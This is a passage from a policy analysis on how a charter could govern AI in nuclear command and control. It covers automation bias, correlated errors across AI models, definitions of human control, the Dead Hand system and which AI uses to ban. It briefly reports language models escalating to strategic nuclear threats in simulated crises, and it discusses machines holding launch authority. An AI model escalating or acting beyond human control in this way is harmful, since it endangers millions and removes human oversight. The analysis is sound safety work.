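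People with a moderate background in AI seemed to trust the AI's advice most. They had a 25 per cent chance of switching their answer after receiving it, compared with 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI and 16 per cent for those who knew most. The measure is rough because it counts a switch to a correct answer the same as a switch to a wrong one.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated the two. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of all trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent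 for the cadets.

The study also found that both groups rejected correct advice in roughly 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably inflated, because it seems to include people who had been right from the start. It counts everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, and the number of trials matches the total of easy rounds with an AI. But people do sometimes overrule a correct machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

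Identifying aircraft for a few bonus points on a course is very different from working in a nuclear warning centre. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people overlook a threat because the machine has not flagged it. Its results are moderately encouraging about training, which may explain the cadets' lower rate, though the design cannot prove it. At the cadets' rate, a trained reviewer would still let through about one wrong recommendation in twelve.

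Better software may help less than expected. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also worried that staff who rely on machines lose the skills they would need when the machine fails. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. One approach it gives for reducing the bias is to make users think slowly and deliberately, though a leader with ten minutes to decide has little opportunity for that.

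Lin's most important argument is that if software alone turns the raw sensor data into a confident recommendation, as Crawford's Rule 14 would permit, even a perfectly sceptical leader could only guess whether to believe it. This argument doesn't depend on bias. Training can't solve the problem because the leader would still lack evidence from another source.

### What a second alarm is worth

A worked example shows how much that other evidence matters. Suppose that a real attack falls in 1 of every 100,000 time windows. A sensor system catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 quiet windows. The probability that an alarm is right is then:

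(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

Ten million windows would contain 100 attacks, and the system would report 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms (99 of 1,099) would be real. The numbers are invented, and the attack rate is far too high for any real state. If each window lasted an hour, that rate would mean a nuclear attack about every eleven years. A lower rate would make any given alarm even less likely to be real.

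If a second system has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the first's, the two will almost never give a false alarm in the same window, and a double alarm is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. A second system that shares all the first's errors adds nothing, and most real pairs would fall somewhere in between.

| How often the second system repeats a false alarm of the first | Real attacks that both report | False alarms that both raise | Chance that a double alarm is right |
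| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only by coincidence | 98 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 1 time in 100 | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 time in 10 | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Always | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

In the third row, the most worrying case, two systems share only a tenth of their false alarms. They look independent in everyday use, but a warning from both is no more likely to be right than wrong.

The same arithmetic helps to weigh the benefits of AI. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. If such software cut the false alarms in the example by 90 per cent, a single alarm would be right about half the time instead of 9 per cent of the time. But Agahi also reports Pentagon plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. If one program interpreted both the satellite and radar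 feeds, its mistakes would appear in both. A state could then end up with what is in effect a single alarm, right about half the time, in place of two less accurate but independent alarms that are right 99.9 per cent of the time when they agree.

Buying AI systems from two suppliers would not guarantee that they fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a rerun of an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers working separately on the same anti-missile program made overlapping mistakes. In the rerun, AI coding agents wrote 48 versions using 23 models and three programming languages, and a substantial share of the failures again coincided. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers give the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *The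 Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three developers' models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This result somewhat overstates the problem, since any two forecasters will err together when an event surprises everyone.

None of these experiments involved missile warning. Programs trained on infrared images and on radar echoes probably have less in common than two chatbots trained on the same internet text. But a government would have to measure how much they have in common, and cannot infer it from which companies supplied them.

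A clause on independent warning could therefore read: "No state shall treat a warning of nuclear attack as confirmed unless it is reported by two sources that share no sensors, processing software or training data. Each state shall show the two reports separately to the people who assess the warning, and shall test how often the sources err together." In the example, this requirement raises the number of missed attacks only slightly, from one in a hundred with a single system to two in a hundred with a pair. The greater military objection is that an attacker could prevent confirmation by blinding one source. States would probably insist on a fallback for that case, but it should not consist of having another program reread the surviving source's data.

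The clause would not prevent every false warning, because two independent sensors can both correctly detect a missile when the launch is only a test. Agahi also distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat, and that judgment takes political and military context that the software may lack.

### Whether ordinary rules would do

Only the reference to training data in that clause concerns AI. The American two-sensor rule already requires something similar, whatever software the sensors use. This supports the view that a charter should set ordinary standards of reliability and authority without naming technologies.

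Lin writes about AI, but he supplies much of the case for relying on general rules. He calls machine learning "just another way of programming" a computer. He considers an application less risky if mistakes do little harm, businesses already do something similar, people have time to review the output, someone can check it against the truth, the rest of the system works without the application, and the worst failures can be contained. All six tests would apply equally well to a program from 1985. He also argues that nobody can judge the risk of AI apart from a state's nuclear posture, including whether the state relies on vulnerable silo-based missiles.

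Naming a technology also dates the text. The specialists who discussed a common code at Stanford in January 2019 could hardly have written a sensible rule about chatbots, and drafters today can foresee the systems of 2033 no better. A rule on "AI" would invite arguments over whether a particular program counts. It might also fail to cover older automation, including the kind of software that gave Petrov's bunker a false missile warning in 1983.

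These are good reasons to keep product names and fashionable terms out of the main text, but they don't show that general rules would cover the failures described above. A state could fully comply with several such rules and still be exposed to those failures.

| General rule | How the failure gets through | What the text would need to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test and certify every software change | New training data or a reworded instruction alters the output, but the code stays the same | Treat changes to data, instructions and settings as software changes |
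| Confirm a warning from two sources | Both sources use models that learned from the same data | Test how often they err together |
| Only the leader may order a launch | The leader sees only what one model reports | Give the leader access to evidence that no model has filtered |
| Protect software against tampering | An adversary corrupts the training data before the software exists | Record where the data came from and check it |

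A careful drafter could put most of the right-hand column into neutral language, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. The practical question is how a military lawyer would read the general version. For example, the 2007 instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff required approval for new or altered hardware and software. Lawyers could disagree about whether new training data alters the software, and people running a programme that is behind schedule have good reason to argue that it does not. The charter could settle the matter with one sentence saying whether it does.

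The reliability rule has a deeper problem that careful wording won't fix, which is that it assumes somebody can measure reliability. This is at least partly feasible for a missile-track classifier, because engineers can count its errors on real launches. For advice in a nuclear crisis, there is no record of right answers. Jensen and colleagues deliberately left correct answers out of their benchmark, partly because experts can disagree sharply. A government that certified such an adviser as "reliable" would be certifying how it behaves without knowing whether its advice is right. Human advisers have no track record in nuclear war either, but a leader can question them, hear them disagree and hold them responsible.

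The case for AI clauses therefore rests mainly on opaque systems, advice that nobody can test and errors that separate systems may share. Chatbots' readiness to escalate in simulated wars adds little to it. The sensible structure is a main text that sets duties by function, such as independent warning and access to unfiltered evidence, whatever the technology. A short annex could then cover any component whose behaviour comes from training on data, and list the additions shown in the table. Defining the annex by that property, rather than by type of system, would cover future systems that learn in the same way. States could revise the annex every few years without reopening the main text, though they could also use the revisions to weaken it.

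## What a rule requiring human control must define

Several nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so a charter would almost certainly include a rule requiring it. But the promises cover different parts of the process from warning to launch, and none defines control. The rule must therefore specify which parts it covers and what counts as human control.

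### What the existing commitments cover

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest commitment in July 2022. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which described their own conduct to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed" that humans must stay in control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published almost the same sentence in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), with "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

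The two wordings cover different parts of a launch sequence. Suppose one program classifies an infrared signal as a missile, a second combines it with radar data into a probability of attack, and a third ranks the strike options. The president picks an option. Software then encodes and sends the order, and a crew checks it and fires. The Lima sentence applies only to the president's choice. The 2022 wording also covers the work of the three programs that inform the choice and the steps that execute it, as long as those actions are "critical".

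In the same working paper, the three governments also promised to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis, and to keep their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. The Lima statement contains neither promise.

The 2022 wording leaves a large gap because it doesn't define which actions are critical. Su and colleagues found that no state, with or without nuclear weapons, had fully defined them. A government could decide that a program for filtering out radar clutter is too minor to be critical, even though the program determines what everyone later in the process sees. "Involvement" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who merely forwards a machine's report is involved.

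The working paper never mentions AI, which is an advantage because its promise then applies to any kind of automation. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave the Lima sentence as "human control, instead of AI" in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). Read narrowly, that version would allow a launch system that followed a few fixed rules and contained no AI.

The Lima statement is narrower, but China joined it and did not join the broader text. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that China and the United States had never made this statement before.

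Efforts to spread the 2022 wording have had mixed results. In 2023 the United States included it in a draft political declaration on military AI. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected in closed meetings, because a rule about human control might seem to legitimise nuclear use if a human ordered it. A charter could address this worry by stating that human control does not make the use of nuclear weapons lawful. In 2024 France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI that includes human control and involvement in nuclear decisions.

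The most recent understanding is also the most loosely worded. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "SI" (superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI) should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons and shows political interest in a rule, but its wording is a poor model because it refers to human involvement rather than control and assumes that the machine makes the decision. Neither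 government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Four competing terms

Governments and experts use four terms for the human role. Most of the official positions below, which Su and colleagues collected, come from United Nations talks on autonomous conventional weapons.

| Term | Meaning | Positions of nuclear-armed states |
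| --- | --- | --- |
| Human in the loop | The machine acts only after a person approves | The United States promises this for nuclear use but applies a lower standard to conventional weapons |
| Human on the loop | The machine acts unless a person stops it | The American in-the-loop promise excludes it for nuclear use; a promise of "human control" alone does not |
| Meaningful human control | No agreed definition; roughly, enough information and power to direct or stop the machine | Russia rejects the word "meaningful"; the United States largely avoids "control"; France stresses a human chain of command, and Pakistan stresses supervision and oversight |
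| Appropriate human judgment | People exercise as much judgment over the use of force as the weapon and situation call for | US policy on autonomous weapons; Britain similarly holds that human involvement varies with context |

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop for presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so the promise would also apply to software that advised on ending a nuclear war. Conventional weapons have a separate standard, which is a problem for a charter because most American NC3 systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions. A program that merges radar tracks might need only "appropriate" human judgment when it supports a conventional operation, but a human in the loop when the same output reaches the president as a nuclear warning.

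Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". On nuclear weapons, Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. The closest Russia has come is a December 2024 interview with Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces. He said the military had not fully studied even the AI it was introducing for routine work, so replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", wording that leaves the question open for later.

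The UN talks have produced a list that is more useful than any of the four terms. A 2024 UN report summarised what states think a human operator must be able to do: exercise judgment, limit the targets, area, duration and scale of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt or switch off the system. The operator also needs enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. Parts of this list don't apply to nuclear weapons. Nobody can interrupt a ballistic missile in flight, so the operator must be able to stop the attack before launch.

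### Five parts that others can test

If a charter used one of the four terms, it would be open to the same dispute as the term itself. The charter could instead list the conditions that make up control and include a test for each.

| Part of control | What the rule would require | A possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | A person with lawful authority orders the launch, after the event that prompts it | Engineers try to produce a valid launch order without that person |
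| Information | The person has evidence that no AI system has selected or summarised | Exercise staff plant an error in the AI summary and see whether contrary evidence gets through |
| Time | The person has long enough to question the evidence | Observers time exercises against a minimum set in advance |
| Understanding | The person knows what AI contributed and how it tends to fail | Examiners question the people who brief the leader |
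| Refusal | The person can say no, and nothing launches if the person does nothing | Staff rehearse a refusal and a silence, and record how the system responds |

The most revealing test is what the system does when nobody answers. A human is in the loop if the system waits, and only on the loop if it goes ahead, regardless of how the manual describes the arrangement.

Understanding is the hardest part to test, and heads of government are unlikely to agree to be tested on it. It still belongs in the rule because, as the retired US Air Force general Shanahan explains, AI in intelligence systems and conventional sensors can shape a leader's picture of a crisis without the leader knowing it was used. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. An adviser can make this disclosure in one sentence, and an auditor can later check whether it was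 true.

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear-armed state intending to put AI directly into NC3. By March 2026 the commander of STRATCOM was describing AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). Both accounts may be right, since STRATCOM's mission is wider than NC3, but American officers already have AI contributions to disclose.

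Together, the five parts give this definition: "A nuclear launch is under human control only if a person with lawful authority orders it after the event that prompts it, has seen evidence not selected or summarised by any AI system, has had time to question that evidence, knows what AI contributed, and could have prevented the launch by refusing or by doing nothing."

Russia might object to this list, just as it objects to discussing degrees of involvement, but the definition leaves each state free to choose who has authority, which sensors to use and how to organise its command. It also omits adjectives like "meaningful" or "appropriate" that governments could dispute, though they would certainly argue over how much time is enough.

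### Four hard cases

A leader learns of an apparent attack and has six minutes to respond, with only a page of AI-written text to go on. An order to launch would satisfy the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. It would probably breach the 2022 promise, because no human controlled the information the leader received. It would clearly fail the definition's requirement on information, and very likely its requirement on time.

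The information a leader receives is fairly easy to fix, because an officer can read out what each sensor reported without the AI's interpretation. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of commanders receiving "algorithm-generated menus" that leave out creative alternatives. A leader who can choose only among three strikes can pick the target but can't decide whether to strike, so the options should always include waiting.

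Time for deliberation is much harder to guarantee, because no wording can create it when an attack leaves only seconds to assess the threat. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

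The rule's requirements for evidence and minimum decision time should apply only to a decision to launch, so that a leader who lacks either can still decide to hold fire. For some states, these requirements would come close to a ban on launch on warning. Governments with vulnerable silo missiles would recognize this immediately, but they might accept a weaker version in which each state sets its own minimum time and tells the others what it is.

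The two-person rule, which Crawford's Rule 7 would apply to launch decisions, protects well against a rogue or unstable individual but much less against an error in information they both rely on. If two officers in a warning centre read the same mistaken AI assessment, both could confirm an attack that isn't happening.

The cadets in the West Point experiment on automation bias accepted wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time. Two officers with that error rate would both accept fewer than 1 in 150 wrong recommendations if they erred independently. The figure would rise to about 1 in 12 if they always made the same errors, and the second officer would then add no protection. A real pair would fall between these figures. The cadets were identifying aircraft, so the figures may not hold for missiles.

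Where a state relies on two people to assess a warning, the definition of human control must also require each to record a judgment before seeing the other's, and at least one to do so before seeing the machine's recommendation. This requirement should not extend to the crews who carry out a launch, because their job is to check that an order is genuine, and two people can do that from the same message.

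The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Some form of it may still be active.

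On this account, Perimeter was only partly automatic because a person took the last step, so it would satisfy the Lima statement. The officer might have had more time than a leader facing incoming missiles, because the attack had already landed. But a machine determined who held authority, using a few fixed rules and no AI in the modern sense. The two conditions it checked could also occur without a war, for instance if a warhead exploded by accident just as communications failed.

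A charter could let leaders delegate launch authority but forbid its automatic transfer by adding one sentence: "No machine may confer authority to launch." Leaders could still name a successor in advance and specify when that person may act. Software could report that the link to the leaders had failed, but the successor would have to judge whether they were really gone, by trying other channels or contacting other commands.

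Removing the officer would produce a true doomsday machine. The definition requires someone to order the launch after the event that prompts it, so that a person can consider whether the situation is the one the leader had in mind. Defenders of the machine could argue that the leader who switched it on had already made the decision, just as British prime ministers write their letters of last resort before they know the circumstances. But a submarine captain opens the letter and can still consider whether the situation is the one the prime minister had in mind.

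An AI that can stop a launch but never start one seems like the safest use of AI in nuclear command. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. Such firebreaks fit easily with human control because they would stop only actions that another machine has started.

A system that could block a president's order would take the final decision away from a human, which would breach the promise on "executing" decisions even if blocking the order was wise. It would also give an enemy a target, since anyone who could trigger the block could disarm the country without firing a shot. A state that feared this might keep a way to bypass the system, and other states would not know whether the system could actually stop an order.

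Permissive action links already block launches automatically, but they aren't generally thought to undermine human control, because authorised people can unlock them with a code. An AI system could work on the same principle by pausing an order, displaying the reason (for example, that two sensors disagree) and waiting for authorised people to confirm or cancel it. The state would lose some time, which would be a serious problem only if its forces couldn't survive an attack.

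### The case for automating the threat

Some analysts think a rule requiring human control would weaken deterrence. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave so little time to respond that a first strike might destroy American command systems before anyone could order retaliation. They proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". An enemy has less reason to try to kill American leaders if it knows that retaliation will follow even when all of them are dead.

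A second argument is that automation could make nuclear threats more believable in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe it in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. If both sides can retaliate, carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicide, so the other side may not believe it. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up the chance to reconsider, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see. Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a danger and do not recommend it, but it explains why a government might refuse to sign.

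*Delegating Destruction* reports three survey experiments in the United Kingdom that tested the idea. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. Members of the public saw one version each, and members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

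| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation raise the estimated chance of nuclear use? | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No; about 39% in both versions |
| Did it lower support for crossing Putin's red line? | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it raise the perceived risk of an accidental launch? | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

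The first survey explicitly told people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two left that sentence out, which made them harder tests. In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the non-automated threat. Automation did not make people significantly more hostile to Russia or more supportive of military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected both reactions, which would have been a disadvantage to the country making the threat.

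The result for MPs matters most because they are closest to real decisions, but it is the least solid. Nine points among 117 people is a difference of about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports a shift of only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale of support. The MPs also became more willing to back down, though they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the attacker, or may have found it easier to justify retreat to voters by pointing to a machine.

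The experiments also assume away the hardest step for a real government, which is proving that the system is on. In the scenario, participants' own intelligence agencies told them it was. In a real crisis, the other side would have to wonder whether Putin had kept a hidden off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this doubt could weaken the threat, but they think even a small chance that the system is on might add to the pressure.

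Another weakness is that throwing away the steering wheel works only if one driver does it. If both do, they crash. Two states with automated threats would lose most of the bargaining advantage, and each would depend on the other's sensors never producing a false alarm. In the experiment's scenario, a single flock of birds or software fault that looked like a NATO strike aircraft could start a nuclear war that neither government had chosen.

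The finding supports a shared rule because automation may give an advantage to whichever state adopts it first, so each state has a reason to want the others bound. If it offered no advantage, states could safely forgo it without an agreement. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz mention international limits on AI and automation in NC3 as a possible response. Such limits would need to include Russia, which, unlike China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, has made no public commitment to human control.

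Lowther and McGiffin's defensive argument is easier to answer, because a state can guarantee retaliation without removing people from the launch decision. It can put missiles on submarines, or delegate authority to officers who are likely to survive. Unlike a machine, some of those officers might refuse to fire after their country was destroyed, but an attacker could hardly count on all of them refusing. Even analysts who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, such as Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, insist on a human in the loop for targeting and use.

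The argument for automated retaliation is stronger for a state with few weapons, no secure submarines and a leader who trusts nobody else with the launch order. An enemy might hope to end such a state's nuclear threat by killing the leader. The definition of human control would still let the leader name successors, but officers given the authority to retaliate could also launch without permission. A leader who feared his own generals more than a software fault might therefore prefer an automated system.

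## Which uses of AI to prohibit, restrict or allow

A rule on human control covers the launch decision and the evidence behind it, but much of the AI that militaries might put into NC3 does other work. A single rule for all of it would be either too lax for AI that advises on strikes or far too strict for AI that manages spare parts. At one end of the range Lin describes, staff in nuclear commands almost certainly use autocomplete to write reports, and nobody objects. At the other end is the launch decision, which Lin says nobody has seriously proposed giving to a computer, though Lowther and McGiffin's plan for automated retaliation came close.

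For the uses in between, Lin says that his six tests of risk share no common scale, and that a use makes more sense the more of them it passes. That is sound advice for an official weighing one purchase, but a charter needs more than a count of tests passed. A program that drafts strike options in a crisis passes two tests, because it resembles commercial software and staff could switch it off without disabling anything else, yet a mistake could kill millions. A charter should put two questions ahead of the rest: how bad is the worst plausible error, and could a person catch it in time?

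The table applies those questions to nine uses. "AI" means software whose behaviour comes from training on data, except for launch authority, where the rule has to cover every kind of automation.

| Use | Possible benefit | Worst plausible error | Could a person catch it in time? | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance and warhead work | Engineers replace parts before they fail | The program passes the same faulty part in every missile | Usually; inspectors have weeks | Allow, with spot checks |
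| Translation | Staff read foreign messages sooner | A conditional warning becomes a threat | Yes, if a linguist reads the original | Allow; a linguist checks every crisis message |
| Staff screening and access | Managers learn of a risky employee sooner | The program misses an unstable officer or locks out a genuine crew | A lock-out, yes; a miss, often not | Restrict: people still review everyone |
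| Network defence | Staff find intruders faster | The program cuts a link that carries a warning or an order | Only if it asks first | Restrict: a person approves any cut to a nuclear link |
| Sensor analysis | Fewer false missile tracks | The program reports missiles that don't exist or discards real ones | Only with evidence from another sensor | Restrict: independent second source, raw readings on display |
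| Attack assessment | A combined picture within seconds | A confident and false verdict that an attack has begun | Hardly, within minutes | Prohibit machine verdicts |
| Strike planning in peacetime | Planners compare more routes and options | A bad assumption hides inside an approved plan | Yes; reviewers have months | Restrict: people approve each plan |
| Strike options in a crisis | The leader gets options sooner | The list omits waiting or favours nuclear use | Hardly, within minutes | Prohibit |
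| Launch authority | Retaliation survives the loss of the leaders | A launch on a false alarm | No | Prohibit for any machine |

Maintenance and warhead work are the least disputed uses of AI. Shanahan puts warhead design, weapon safety and scientific discovery among the uses with clear value and minimal risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, already uses AI in its modernisation programme, as The Washington Times (2025) reported from a nominee's Senate testimony.

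Staff screening is one of Lin's examples of AI that could strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for drug misuse, financial trouble, criminal conduct and other warning signs. Software could flag items in that information for a person to examine, and it could help identify staff at the door by their gait. But reviewers look only at the people the software flags, so an officer it misses appears to have been cleared. Human reviews therefore have to continue for everyone.

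Strike options need one rule for those prepared in advance and another for those generated during a crisis, because the time for review differs so much. Lin likewise distinguishes selecting targets in advance, when staff can check the work, from selecting them in real time. A leader in a crisis could still use a plan that AI helped to draft years earlier, provided that people had approved it since. Last-minute input from a language model would be less reassuring. In Payne's simulated crises, 76 per cent of games reached threats of strategic nuclear war, and the models tended to treat total annihilation, rather than the first use of a nuclear weapon, as the threshold that mattered.

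The ban on AI verdicts in attack assessment is the most debatable entry. Sensor analysis establishes whether an object is a missile and where it is heading, while attack assessment establishes whether the country is under nuclear attack, a judgment for which software has no real examples to learn from. Under the proposed rule, AI could track objects, calculate impact points and flag conflicting sensor readings, but it could not declare an attack or estimate the probability of one. STRATCOM could fairly object that officers, who also make mistakes, would then have to combine the evidence themselves under great pressure. If governments rejected the ban for that reason, they could fall back on the human-control rule that at least one officer must record a judgment before seeing the AI's.

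### Where the existing schemes disagree

The published schemes agree that no machine should decide on a launch by itself. They differ on advice and, most sharply, on early warning.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes the strictest rules. It would prohibit AI launch decisions "regardless of human oversight" and either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or confine it within precise technical limits. The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group would accept AI as decision support if people assessed its output. Lin lists providing options for commanders as a possibly helpful use, but thinks AI is better suited to optimisation than to recommending a course of action, which depends on judgment.

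The dispute over early warning was clearest at a January 2025 debate, published as *PONI Live Debate* (2025) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Sarah Mineiro, an associate of its aerospace programme, argued that AI suits almost all of NC3 and already processes missile-warning data. Her one exception was automated weapons release "with humans not on the loop". Her exception, read literally, would still permit a system that launches weapons unless someone stops it, though she had warned the audience that she was exaggerating a little for the debate. She also used a broad legal definition of AI that covers much older software, so her claim about current warning systems doesn't show that they use machine learning.

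Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, opposed her. He accepted AI for designing computer chips but not for nuclear decision-making. In 2003, Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft while the systems' operators were nominally in control. Scharre's main fear was that an AI system would work well in peacetime, gain its users' trust, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. His broader claim that AI cannot adapt to new situations is weaker now because models have improved a great deal since he made it, but data from nuclear wars is still scarce.

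Mineiro and Scharre were partly talking about different tasks. A rocket plume looks much the same in peace and war, so a good peacetime record is fair evidence that a program would recognise plumes in war, though weaker evidence that it would handle decoys or hundreds of launches at once. Mineiro's case is strong for sensor analysis and Scharre's for attack assessment, but each is weak for the other task.

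A ban on all AI in early warning would also come late. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems where AI supports situational awareness and decision-making. A narrower agreement on human involvement in early warning may be possible. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that the United States and China might share an interest in one, since both want to avoid an inadvertent war.

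Lin thinks states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in nuclear command, because compliance would be hard to verify. Satellites can monitor a missile silo, but even an inspector on site could not be sure what a computer does, because a determined state could disguise its code. The unlikelihood of agreement is one of Lin's five principles. The others are that people remain the most important part of nuclear command, that nobody should judge AI apart from a state's nuclear posture, that each state can reduce the risks of its own AI even without an agreement, and that AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

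His argument is strongest for capabilities that help a state strike first, such as finding enemy submarines, because a state that cheated would gain an advantage over one that complied. It is weaker for most of the rules in the table. A government that secretly let software declare attacks would increase its own risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Some governments might accept that risk for speed, but a charter can rely partly on self-interest for compliance with these rules.

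Shanahan's position complicates any scheme that sorts AI by function. In 2025 he acknowledged that AI could make early warning more stable, but judged that faster nuclear decisions or less human involvement would probably do more harm than good. He worried most that uses that each look safe may be dangerous together, because an error in one model can grow as it passes through connected systems. By September 2026, he thought developments in AI had made these risks worse (Shanahan 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*). He said the most consequential risks might come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and increasingly acts on their behalf, rather than from AI with authority over the weapons. He also warned of "epistemic capture", which he called more insidious than the familiar problem of automation bias.

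One more rule in the table can address this concern. When one AI system's output feeds another function, the stricter of the two rules applies. For example, a translation program that helps a clerk read a foreign newspaper needs little supervision, but if its output goes into an attack assessment, an officer has to see the original text and a linguist's reading of it.

Published accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their argument from two years earlier that AI in nuclear operations brings both opportunities and risks. They found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. They welcomed China's 2024 statement on human control as a first step they had recommended, but thought much work remained. Three months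 later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that integration was under way without adequate safeguards.

Both descriptions can be true. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI for intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran. These systems worry Shanahan because they influence what a leader believes about an adversary long before a nuclear warning arrives. A charter that applied only to AI in the launch chain would leave them out and regulate the area where AI is being adopted most slowly.

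### Whether AI buys leaders time

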